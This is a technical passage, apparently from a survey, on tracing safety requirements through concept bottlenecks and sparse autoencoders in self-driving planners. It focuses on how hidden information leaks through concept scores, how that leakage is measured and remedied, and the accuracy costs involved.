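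UniAD (2023) has more readable outputs. It detects and tracks objects, draws a map, and predicts both motion and occupied space. However, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the designs that connect perception and planning through hidden representations. The planner can therefore respond to an object that the detector does not display, or ignore one that it does. The paper also mentions that UniAD adjusts its path after planning. A readable map used at that stage can rule out a path, but it doesn't show why the planner proposed it.

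Extra outputs can improve driving even when the planner never receives them, because training for them changes the features that the planner does receive. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by training existing planners to also locate and classify traffic lights and signs. For one planner, VAD, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.72 m to 0.63 m, and the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. These results are a good reason to add the training target, but they don't show that the planner's decision depends on the displayed colour of the light.

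Another version was closer to a bottleneck. A second module identifies which lights and signs apply to the car's lane and where the lane leads, then describes them in a sentence. A language network encodes the sentence, and the planner receives this encoding along with its hidden features. Used alone, this module gave a path error of 0.62 m and a collision rate of 0.16%. The readable information enters the decision, but so do the hidden features. An engineer could change "green" to "red" in the sentence and see whether the car stops. If it stops on every test scene, the requirement has some support. If it sometimes drives on, the hidden features have probably outweighed the sentence.

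Holtz and colleagues, several of them at Mercedes-Benz, studied how much of the hidden representation a planner should receive. Their starting point was a design whose planner runs independently of the auxiliary outputs. They kept object detection as a training target and dropped the other auxiliary tasks, which had slowed the system down without clearly improving its driving. The planner receives a grid of features that represents the scene from above. They masked the sides of the grid and merged neighbouring cells, and then tested the planners on 220 short routes in CARLA:

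| Feature cells given to the planner | Routes completed successfully | Average path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The planner drove better with less information, until the compression went too far. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the full grid allowed the planner to memorise landmarks from the training routes. Without compression, it also paid attention to distant places that were often hidden or irrelevant. The result is encouraging for concept bottlenecks because it suggests that a narrow connection between perception and planning need not make driving worse. But the 375 remaining cells have no names, so the smaller planner is no easier to trace than the larger one.

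The last column also matters for any evidence based on recordings. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the planned path with what a human driver did, and the plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Between the first and fourth rows, the open-loop error hardly changed, while the closed-loop success rate rose by 21 points.

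A driving network can also pass the test while leaving the role of its concepts unclear. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues worked with researchers at Toyota to apply concept bottlenecks to driving video. Their concepts are 643 phrases, such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity", written by a language model or adapted from human descriptions of scenes. A vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits each image. A second network uses the sequence of scores to predict the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. It also receives the car's recent speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead.

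All these inputs have names, so no information reaches the prediction through an unnamed one. But one of them, the earlier distance, is nearly enough to predict the distance on its own. On one dataset, a version with 48 randomly chosen phrases predicted the distance with an average error of 2 cm, while the full set gave 4.21 m. Scores for how well 48 phrases fit an image seem very unlikely to give a distance to within 2 cm, so the earlier distance probably supplied most of the answer. The image features did have some effect, because a version with ordinary image features in place of the phrases was off by 26.5 m on the same data. Engineers could measure what the phrases contribute by holding their scores at average values and seeing how much the error grows.

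The phrases would also be a poor basis for requirements. Echterhoff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the three leading phrases for short videos. They judged all three correct in only 23% of the ratings on one dataset and 19% on the other. Some phrases are also near duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", so a requirement about pedestrians would have to cover each variant.

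Even if the planner does not use the displayed traffic light, a separate program could compare it with the planned path and reject a path that runs a red light. The requirement to stop at red lights would then trace to the light detector and this program, but not to the planner.

### Concepts extracted from finished planners

In 2026, researchers began looking for concepts inside planners that engineers had trained without any. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a planner's internal values as a combination of a few patterns. If $x$ is the vector of internal values for one possible path, the autoencoder finds a code $z$ such that

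$$x \approx Dz, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ entries of } z \text{ not equal to zero}.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the space of internal values, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $Dz$. Because only a few entries of $z$ can be active at once, each one is more likely to stand for a single thing, such as a car ahead.

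Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to GTRS, a planner that scores a fixed set of paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring stage, so the scores came from $Dz$ instead of $x$. The autoencoder had 256 features, of which at most 64 were active at a time. It resembles a concept bottleneck with soft values, except that its features have no names. Motzkus and Bernhard infer what a feature means from the scenes that activate it most, and they consider this generally infeasible for every feature.

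The findings are useful to a safety engineer. One feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. A planner that relies on this correlation might misjudge a red light on an empty road. In a second planner, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features. An engineer could not claim that such a planner takes account of vehicles approaching from behind, even though the car has a rear camera.

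They then switched off three features and measured the planner's driving again, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | All features | Three switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The car became safer and slower, without any retraining. The combined score also exceeded the 0.524 of the planner without an autoencoder. However, similar autoencoders of different sizes scored from 0.418 to 0.552 with every feature left on. That spread is wider than the gain from switching off the three features, so changing the autoencoder alone can move the score by as much. The choice of features also had little to do with concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the first because it lowered several scores at once,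 and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. An assessor would want to know what the car had stopped responding to, which cannot be determined from the better score.

Three months later, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, drew the same distinction between displayed outputs and the features that a planner uses. They built a planner that uses a single front camera and trained autoencoders on its internal values. Groups of features that tended to activate together correctly indicated whether the car was going straight, left or right in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives the intended direction as an input, which makes this result less impressive. The intended direction and the car's recent motion directly explained half of the variation in the features. The image explained 14.3% directly and another 18.5%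 in combination with the other two.

Their best evidence that the planner responds to the scene comes from editing images to change a green light to red while keeping all other inputs the same. A small set of features changed strongly, and in the example they show, the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Engineers could use such pairs of images to test any planner, with or without named concepts, because only one thing differs between the two.

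Gagvani and colleagues then checked whether the features that responded to an edit also caused the braking. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red and the planner uses it to decide to stop, amplifying it by hand should make the car brake harder. They tested this for red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. They acknowledge that some of the features do not have a clear effect on braking. All their tests were open-loop, and open-loop tests missed the large differences in driving that Holtz and colleagues found.

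Numeric requirements are even harder to attach to extracted features, because a feature's activation has no unit. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead, and these differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. To apply a tolerance of 1.75 m, engineers would have to combine such features into an estimate in metres, show that the estimate is accurate at around 28 m for every type and colour of car, and show that the planner brakes because of that estimate.

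## Testing whether concept values carry hidden information

A concept accuracy test compares each predicted value with its label. It can give a perfect result even when the predicted values carry information beyond what the named concepts mean, which is called leakage. If the decision head $f$ uses that information, part of the car's behaviour depends on something that no requirement mentions. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage, and each one misses some kinds of leakage.

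### Half a bit at a traffic light

Suppose a car approaches a traffic light. The light is either red or green, and it either governs the car's lane or doesn't, with all four combinations equally likely. The car must stop only if the light is red and governs its lane, which is one case in four. The engineers put "red" on the list of concepts but forget "governs the car's lane".

Information theory gives a way to count what is missing. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the right answer $Y$ is, in bits. The mutual information $I(A;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, for someone who knows $A$:

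$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

The probability of "stop" is 1/4, so $H(Y)$ is 0.811 bit. If the light is green, the car continues, so no uncertainty remains. If it is red, stopping and continuing are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Half the lights are red, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bit. The true concept "red" therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit about stopping.

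A decision head that receives only the true colour can be right at most 75% of the time. It can reach that accuracy by stopping at every red light, which is unnecessary in a quarter of all cases, or by never stopping, which is far more dangerous.

Now suppose training produces a soft score for "red" of 0.1 for green lights, 0.7 for red lights that govern another lane, and 0.9 for red lights that govern the car's own lane. With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is correct on every image. But $f$ can be right every time by stopping whenever the score exceeds 0.8. The score therefore carries all 0.811 bit of information about whether to stop, 0.5 bit more than the colour does.

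The extra half bit is untraced behaviour. Nobody wrote a requirement for how the network decides which lane a light governs, or labelled or tested that property. If the network learned that lights near the middle of the image govern the car's lane, it could drive through a red light on a bend. The engineers would then look for the fault in the "red" concept, which passes every test.

### How the information gets in

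A yes-or-no value can hold at most 1 bit. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can hold up to 6.7 bits, so soft scores can carry much more information than their concept requires. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training rewards each score for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, they note, a score could encode the whole image and still meet the training objective.

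Joint training encourages the concept predictor $g$ to encode extra information about the answer in its concept scores, because this lowers the task loss. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, using a task with two yes-or-no concepts where the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. They varied $\lambda$, the weight of the concept losses. At $\lambda = 1$, the scores for the first concept already differed according to the second concept and the answer. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution of those scores resembled the answer more than the first concept. The two concepts fully determine the answer in this task, so the network leaked information even though the concept list was complete.

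In further experiments, Parisini and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but did not remove it, and the level at which it stopped falling depended on the type of network. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, either task accuracy dropped or leakage rose again. Logits responded less to a higher $\lambda$ than probabilities did.

Another cause on their list is a "misspecified" head, one that cannot represent the true relation between the concepts and the answer. For example, a linear head cannot compute "warn if exactly one of the two doors is open". In joint training, $g$ can compensate by shifting its door scores until a linear head gets the answer right. A very simple head is easy to check, but if it is too simple for the task, the missing calculation may move into $g$, where nobody can check it.

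Leakage can also arise when $g$ never receives the task labels. Lights for other lanes are often farther from the camera, so a predictor trained only on colour may give them a score of 0.7 instead of 0.9. If the engineers then train $f$ on these scores, $f$ can learn to use the difference.

Finally, $g$ may rely on the wrong part of the image. A "red" output that responds partly to the brake lights of the cars ahead carries information about traffic in the car's own lane. A threshold doesn't prevent this, because the brake lights can raise the score enough to change the output from "no" to "yes".

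Researchers noticed these problems within a year of the paper that named concept bottlenecks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output, and found that concept predictions relied on the wrong parts of the image. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (also 2021) that a decision head can use the information that soft scores carry about other concepts or the answer.

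In 2022, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, connected leakage to incomplete concept lists, where the image contains information about the answer that the concepts lack. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the paper's remedies were to give $f$ yes-or-no values and to model how the concepts depend on one another. These early papers established that leakage happens, but engineers still need a way to measure how much occurs in a particular network.

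### Three ways to put a number on it

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage and define a score for each. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the answer in a concept's score:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the traffic-light example, this is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811, or about 0.62. A value of 0 means the score reveals no more about the answer than the true concept does.

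Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is extra information about another concept. To measure it, Parisini and colleagues scale the information that two values share by their entropies, written here as $N$, and compare the predicted pair with the true pair:

$$N(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - N(c_i,c_j)\bigr).$$

Subtracting the second term corrects for concepts that really occur together, such as "octagonal" and "stop". If the engineers add a correct yes-or-no concept "governs our lane" to the example but leave the scores for "red" unchanged, the ICL between the two concepts is 0.41, although colour and lane are independent.

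Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask how much all the predicted values together reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

To estimate the leakage, they train two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept values alone and the other from both the true and predicted values. The average log loss of each classifier estimates the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the two estimates is the leakage. In the example, the leakage is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bit.

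The LEAK score that Debole and colleagues used on their machine-labelled networks works with classification scores. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the first $\ell$ true concepts and another on the first $\ell$ predicted ones, and subtract the first one's $F_1$ score from the second's. Then they average the gaps:

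$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

A concept that is only weakly related to the answer should predict it badly. Suppose a network that classifies celebrities as male or female has a concept "young". If the network's score for "young" predicts "male" much better than the true value does, the score must contain other information. Debole and colleagues give the example of information about a basketball team's name on the person's shirt.

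The traffic light shows how differently the three measures can behave. The values below are exact, and assume that a classifier which receives only the true colour stops at every red light:

| What the "red" output does | Concept accuracy | CTL | LEAK | Makonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the colour and nothing else | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 for red lights of other lanes, 0.9 for ours | 100% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 bit |
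| 0.9 for red lights of other lanes, 0.7 for ours | 100% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 bit |
| Responds to the lane and ignores the colour | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bit |
| 0.7 and 0.9 as above, with "governs our lane" added to the list | 100% | 0.62 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

LEAK misses the case in which red lights for the car's own lane score 0.7, because a linear classifier on one score can apply only one threshold, and no single threshold separates 0.7 from both 0.1 and 0.9. A decision head with a hidden layer could still separate 0.7 from the other two scores. LEAK also depends on the order of the concepts. Once "governs our lane" is on the list, it correlates with stopping exactly as strongly as "red" does, and LEAK is 1 if "red" comes first and 0 if it comes second.

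CTL compares amounts of information without checking what the information is about. It misses an output that responds only to the lane, because lane and colour each happen to carry 0.311 bit of information about stopping. Here a concept accuracy of 50% would reveal the fault. In a less extreme case, a score might lose some information about its own concept and gain as much about something else, and both CTL and concept accuracy could look acceptable.

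The estimator from Makonnen and colleagues misses leakage when the list of concepts is complete. If colour and lane together determine the answer, the predicted values can't add any information, so the estimate is 0. But $f$ could still get all its information from the "red" score and not use "governs our lane", in which case a requirement attached to the lane concept would have no effect on the car. The network in the two-concept task of Parisini and colleagues leaked in this way. Engineers therefore need at least both CTL and the conditional measure, plus ICL to see which concepts the leaked information is about.

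All three measures average over images, which can hide a dangerous leak. If an ambulance requires a stop in one image in a thousand, the entropy of that event is only 0.011 bit, so hidden information about it can't exceed that amount. Averaging over concepts has a similar effect, since one concept with a CTL of 0.62 among 43 clean ones adds only 0.014 to the mean. Parisini and colleagues also report a score for each concept. A safety engineer should use these per-concept scores and compute them separately for the images that matter to each hazard.

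### Do the measures work on real networks?

On a trained network, engineers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of images. To validate their scores, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of networks with nearly the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage. They gave each decision head the true concept values and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained on true values. A head that had relied on hidden information should do worse:

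| Dataset | Network | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
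| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last pair, both networks got every concept and every answer right, yet one of the heads lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received the correct concept values. This should worry anyone who relies on accuracy as evidence. A reviewer who checked this head against requirements on the concepts would find that it violated many of them. The measurement needs only the labelled test set and the head.

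CTL and ICL identified the leakier network in all three pairs. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, comes from training a small network to predict every other concept from each concept's values. It did not identify the leakier network in all three pairs, because its results varied too much between repeated evaluations. It was also well above zero for networks with hard concepts, which cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition.

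They then compared the scores with the accuracy lost on true concepts across many networks in eight test settings. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the older score. CTL correlated more strongly than the older score in every setting, and ICL did so in five. CTL's lowest correlation, 0.49, came from photographs of skin lesions, one of only two datasets with real images. CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation there.

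Parisini and colleagues explain that a drop in accuracy on true concepts, the measure that CTL and ICL are compared against, proves that a network leaks, but that a network can also leak without one. The correlations therefore show how well CTL and ICL find leakage that this simpler test also detects, but little about how well they find leakage it misses.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. They generated 500 or 2,500 input features, used some to produce the true concepts, and mixed the rest into the predicted concept values. Both groups influenced the answer. Assigning more features to the true concepts left fewer to leak. Across 30 levels of leakage and several dataset sizes, the estimates usually fell as leakage decreased, but how smoothly depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision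 trees, was the most reliable.

Some estimates were negative, although the true amount of information can't be. This happens when the classifier that receives more inputs makes worse predictions, for example because it has too little data to learn which inputs matter. The same fault can produce an estimate near zero when there is real leakage. In the traffic-light example, if that classifier had a loss of 0.4 bit instead of the achievable 0, the estimate would fall from 0.5 bit to 0.1. Overconfident classifiers also distort the estimate, so Makonnen and colleagues adjusted the predicted probabilities to match how often the predictions were right.

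Their experiments mainly show that the estimate falls when leakage falls. They do not establish that an estimate of 0.1 bit corresponds to 0.1 bit of actual leakage. The criterion that Parisini and colleagues propose is also meant for comparing two networks and does not determine whether either is acceptable. An engineer can use either method to choose between design versions, but neither paper gives a limit below which a concept's leakage would be low enough for a safety requirement.

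The loss of the classifier that receives only the true concepts also estimates $H(y \mid c)$, the uncertainty about $y$ that remains when every concept is right. If this is clearly above zero, either the concept list is incomplete or some labels are wrong. Engineers can find this out before they train $g$. In the example, they would have seen from the missing half bit that colour alone was not enough.

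### A score near zero from a network that ignores its concepts

A low leakage score can also mean that the network does not use the concepts in its decisions. Suppose the "red" output is exactly 0 or 1 and always correct, but $f$ also receives unnamed values through a side channel and takes both colour and lane from those. All the measures above give 0 for "red", because this output contains only the colour. Replacing it with the true value doesn't reduce accuracy either, since $f$ does not use it.

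Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Measuring What Matters*, using a benchmark they built to find such faults. The networks must sort small pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers generate every robot from known body parts and know the rule that determines its type, so they can tell exactly what a network should have learned. In some experiments, they trained networks on concepts that a machine had labelled or chosen, and then gave the networks the true concept values.

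When an ordinary concept bottleneck with machine-labelled concepts received these corrections, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each network's own concept scores to 0 or 1, so that 0.7 became 1 and 0.2 became 0, and fed them back in. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the networks had relied on information in the exact scores.

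Engineers can run this test on any network with soft concepts, without concept labels. However, a head that has only received scores between 0.3 and 0.8 may also perform badly on 0s and 1s because they are unfamiliar. To check for this, engineers could retrain the head on the thresholded values. If accuracy recovers, the old head probably failed only because the values were unfamiliar. If it doesn't, the exact scores contained information that the yes-or-no values lack.

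The concept embedding model, which passes $f$ a vector for each concept, behaved quite differently. Its accuracy was 84.8% both before and after the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot's concepts only if the estimated chance of this changing the answer was more than 20%, which for this model was true of only about 5% of robots. The model most likely took its answers from the rest of the vectors and hardly used the concept values. A test based on the drop in accuracy would therefore overrate it as a candidate for a trace, giving it an almost perfect score.

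A leakage measure can also overstate the effect of hidden information on the decision. In another experiment, the list of concepts did not cover four of the ten types of foot. A separate classifier could identify the foot shape of the uncovered robots from the model's vectors with 99% accuracy, but a classifier trained on the covered types was unreliable, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 90%. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that the decision head had no way of learning to use.

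For these reasons, a leakage score needs to be paired with a test of whether the decision depends on the concept. Engineers can hold the image fixed, change one concept value, and check that the output changes wherever the requirement specifies a change. In the traffic-light example, changing "governs our lane" from yes to no at a red light must change the output from "stop" to "continue".

### Thresholds, added concepts and a penalty

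The simplest remedy is to threshold the scores. In the example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become "yes", which removes the information about the lane. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, revealing that the concept list is incomplete.

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat leakage from hard concepts as zero by definition, and they found CTL and ICL scores close to zero for networks with hard concepts on every dataset they tested. Makonnen and colleagues, however, cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the finding that hard concepts also leak, though less. Both may be right, because Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for networks whose two parts are trained independently. In independent training, $f$ learns from true concept labels, so it cannot learn $g$'s typical mistakes. In sequential training, $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions, including the mistakes,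 which may explain some of the 57 signs that the traffic-sign classifier labeled correctly from wrong concepts.

A simple bound shows how much such mistakes could carry. Once the true value is known, a yes-or-no prediction adds only whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of images, it can therefore carry at most

$$h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

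bits of hidden information. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.08 bit. That is little for one concept, but over 43 concepts it adds up to as much as 3.5 bits, while identifying one of 43 sign classes takes at most 5.4. Real mistakes will rarely come close to this limit, because they would have to form a code that $f$ can read. Still, the bound is convenient for an assessor, since it follows from error rates that the engineers have to measure anyway. Independent training deals with the remaining risk by keeping the mistakes out of the head's training data.

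If engineers can find the missing concept, adding it is the best remedy. With both "red" and "governs our lane" as hard concepts, $f$ becomes a table with four rows and can be right every time without hidden information. The leak can help engineers find the missing concept. They could take all the images that truly show a red light, sort them by score, and look at both ends of the list. If the low scores mostly belong to lights for other lanes, the missing concept is "governs our lane".

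This remedy is limited because some missing concepts are not in the input. Parisini and colleagues describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not include. A network trained on the samples may encode clues about spread in its score for grade. The engineers would need another source of data, such as a scan, as well as another label.

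Adding concepts makes leakage unnecessary but doesn't prevent it. Soft scores under joint training can still leak information when the concept list is complete, as the two-concept task showed, so engineers should combine this remedy with thresholds or another constraint.

For concepts that have to stay soft, Almudévar and colleagues propose a "minimal" concept bottleneck model, which adds a penalty to the training objective. A small extra component, the representation head, predicts each score from the true concept alone, and the penalty grows with the difference between this prediction and the actual score. A score that contains only the colour, for example, can be predicted from the colour. The penalty pushes $I(\hat c_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information about the image that remains in the score once the concept is known, towards zero.

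For a yes-or-no concept, the method takes a simple form. The target $t_j$ for the score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the network adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each score, and the penalty is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\left(\hat c_j - t_j\right)^2,$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the score before the noise, and $\gamma$ sets the strength.

The traffic light example shows how strong the penalty must be. Suppose training raises the score for red lights by $\delta$ when they govern the car's lane and lowers it by $\delta$ when they don't. Half of all lights are red, so this increases the penalty by $\gamma\delta^2/4$ on average. Because of the noise, the shift can lower the task loss by at most about $\delta^2/4$. Leaking therefore reduces the total loss only if $\gamma$ is less than 1. With a penalty that weak, training could still produce a small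 leak, and the engineers would have to measure it.

Unlike a threshold, the penalty also works for continuous concepts, because the target is a multiple of the concept's true value. It could therefore be useful for driving systems, which need the distance to an obstacle as a number. The second decimal place of that number could carry a good deal of hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues report that the penalty produces a true bottleneck in their experiments. But because it is a training objective, low leakage on the training images does not guarantee low leakage on a foggy night. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a strong penalty will lower accuracy for the same reason that a threshold does.

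None of these remedies helps when $g$ recognises a concept by something that always accompanies it, such as recognising "octagonal" by the word "stop". The scores may then contain no extra information, in which case every leakage measure is zero and the penalty has nothing to remove.

### Is leakage always harmful?

Debole and colleagues say in a footnote to their LEAK score that it is unclear whether engineers should always avoid leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga developed this doubt into a full argument in 2026. He groups the objections to leakage by whether they concern correcting concepts, interpretability or safety. To the first group, he replies that some leaky networks respond very well to corrections, especially if engineers train them with the additional loss for answers based on true concept values. Those experiments are convincing for corrections, but a trace has to meet a stricter condition.

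In one of his own experiments, he took an ordinary network without any concept losses, picked one internal value for each of 22 bird concepts, and trained the network to give the right answer when he replaced those values with the true concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, but its own values were mediocre predictions of the concepts. Given one image with a concept and one without it, the value was higher for the image with the concept 81% of the time, compared with 94% in a strict bottleneck. So a network can respond correctly to corrected concepts even when the values it computes itself, which it would use on the road, are often wrong.

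Against the second group, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics call leaky networks "uninterpretable" without defining the word, so nobody can test the claim. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it doesn't apply when the purpose is a trace, because a trace comes with a definite test. If a requirement refers only to named concepts, the network must meet it on every image with those concept values. The network fails if it outputs "continue" for even one image whose concept values require "stop". This test is the kind of criterion he asks researchers to state, one that evidence could prove wrong.

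A strict bottleneck's trace can fully explain its answers even when the concept list is incomplete. He also disputes this, and concludes that leaky networks are no worse in this respect. If "red" is the only concept, a strict bottleneck stops at every red light, and "the light was red" is the complete reason each time. The short list makes it less accurate, but its unnecessary stops appear in the test results, and the engineers can see from the list why they happen. The leaky network makes no such mistakes in the test, and its dependence on a lane detector the engineers don't know about stays hidden until that detector fails.

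His formal definition of benign leakage is stricter than the general argument suggests. Let $\bar C_i$ be the part of a concept's representation that a person can correct and $R$ the remaining, unnamed part. Leakage is benign if

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. The first condition requires the unnamed part to supply everything that the list lacks. The second requires the correctable part to contribute as much as the true concept would.

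The traffic light example fails the second condition even in the tidiest possible design, with a yes-or-no value for "red" and a separate unnamed value for the lane. The colour provides 0.5 bit of information when the head also has the lane value, but only 0.311 bit on its own, because the lane determines whether a red light applies to the car. In many safety requirements, one condition similarly determines whether another applies, so benign leakage in the strict sense may be rare where a trace matters most.

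On safety, Espinosa Zarlenga leaves the problem of shortcuts to general research on neural networks. He is right that removing leakage would not remove shortcuts, as the example of "octagonal" and "stop" shows. But named concepts are meant to make a network's unwanted functions easier to find, and leakage can hide those functions. Leakage may also be a security risk. Parisini and colleagues mention work in which attackers used it to help plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's answers.

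He is right that concept lists are usually incomplete, and if the engineers can't complete the list, keeping unnamed information apart from the named concepts, as he advises, also helps traceability. With a hard value for "red" and a declared side channel for the lane, a reviewer knows that the decision has an untraced input, and the engineers can limit its influence or record when it changed the answer. If the same half bit is inside the "red" score, there is no separate input to limit, and even the requirement on the colour of the light no longer describes what the car does.

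## Estimating the accuracy cost

Removing hidden information from the concept values often makes a network less accurate, so engineers need to measure the drop and find its cause. The traffic-sign classifier scored 97.34%, compared with 99.06% for a plain network, but these scores alone do not identify what to repair. The list may lack a concept that the answer depends on, which would require new labels. The concept predictor $g$ may get concepts wrong, which would require better training. The thresholds may also discard useful detail in the predictor's scores, which would require different thresholds or a return to soft scores.

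### What no decision head can recover

Suppose two images have the same concept values but need different answers. The decision head $f$ receives the same input for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong, however well the engineers design it. If $p(c)$ is the share of images with concept values $c$, and $p(y \mid c)$ is the share of those images whose right answer is $y$, the best possible accuracy is

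$$A_{\max} = \sum_c p(c)\,\max_y p(y \mid c).$$

Before training anything, engineers can estimate how much accuracy a concept bottleneck will lose. They group the labelled images that have identical concept values and calculate the share of images that have their group's most common answer. For the traffic light with only "red" on the list, the share is 75%. With dozens of concepts, many groups contain a single image, so the share is near 100% even if the concepts are useless. In that case, engineers have to train a head on the true concept values and test it on new images.

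The data-processing inequality expresses the same limit in terms of information: processing a value cannot add information about the answer. The proof splits the information that the image $X$ and the predicted concepts $\hat C$ jointly carry about the answer $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;\hat C \mid X) \;=\; I(Y;\hat C) + I(Y;X \mid \hat C).$$

Since $g$ computes the concept values from the image alone, someone who has the image learns nothing more from them, and $I(Y;\hat C \mid X)$ is zero. Therefore

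$$I(Y;\hat C) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X \mid \hat C).$$

The last term is the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the concept values. The head's only input is $\hat C$, so by the same argument its output cannot contain more information about the answer than $\hat C$ does. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list of concepts complete if the corresponding term for the true concepts, $I(Y;X \mid C)$, is close to zero.

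The inequality limits how accurate $f$ can be given the values it receives, but soft scores can contain more information than the true concepts. A leaky network can therefore exceed the $A_{\max}$ that engineers calculate from the labels, so a result above $A_{\max}$ is a sign of leakage and doesn't show that the concept list is good. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. The network was still highly accurate with soft scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, with hard values.

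### Training the head three times

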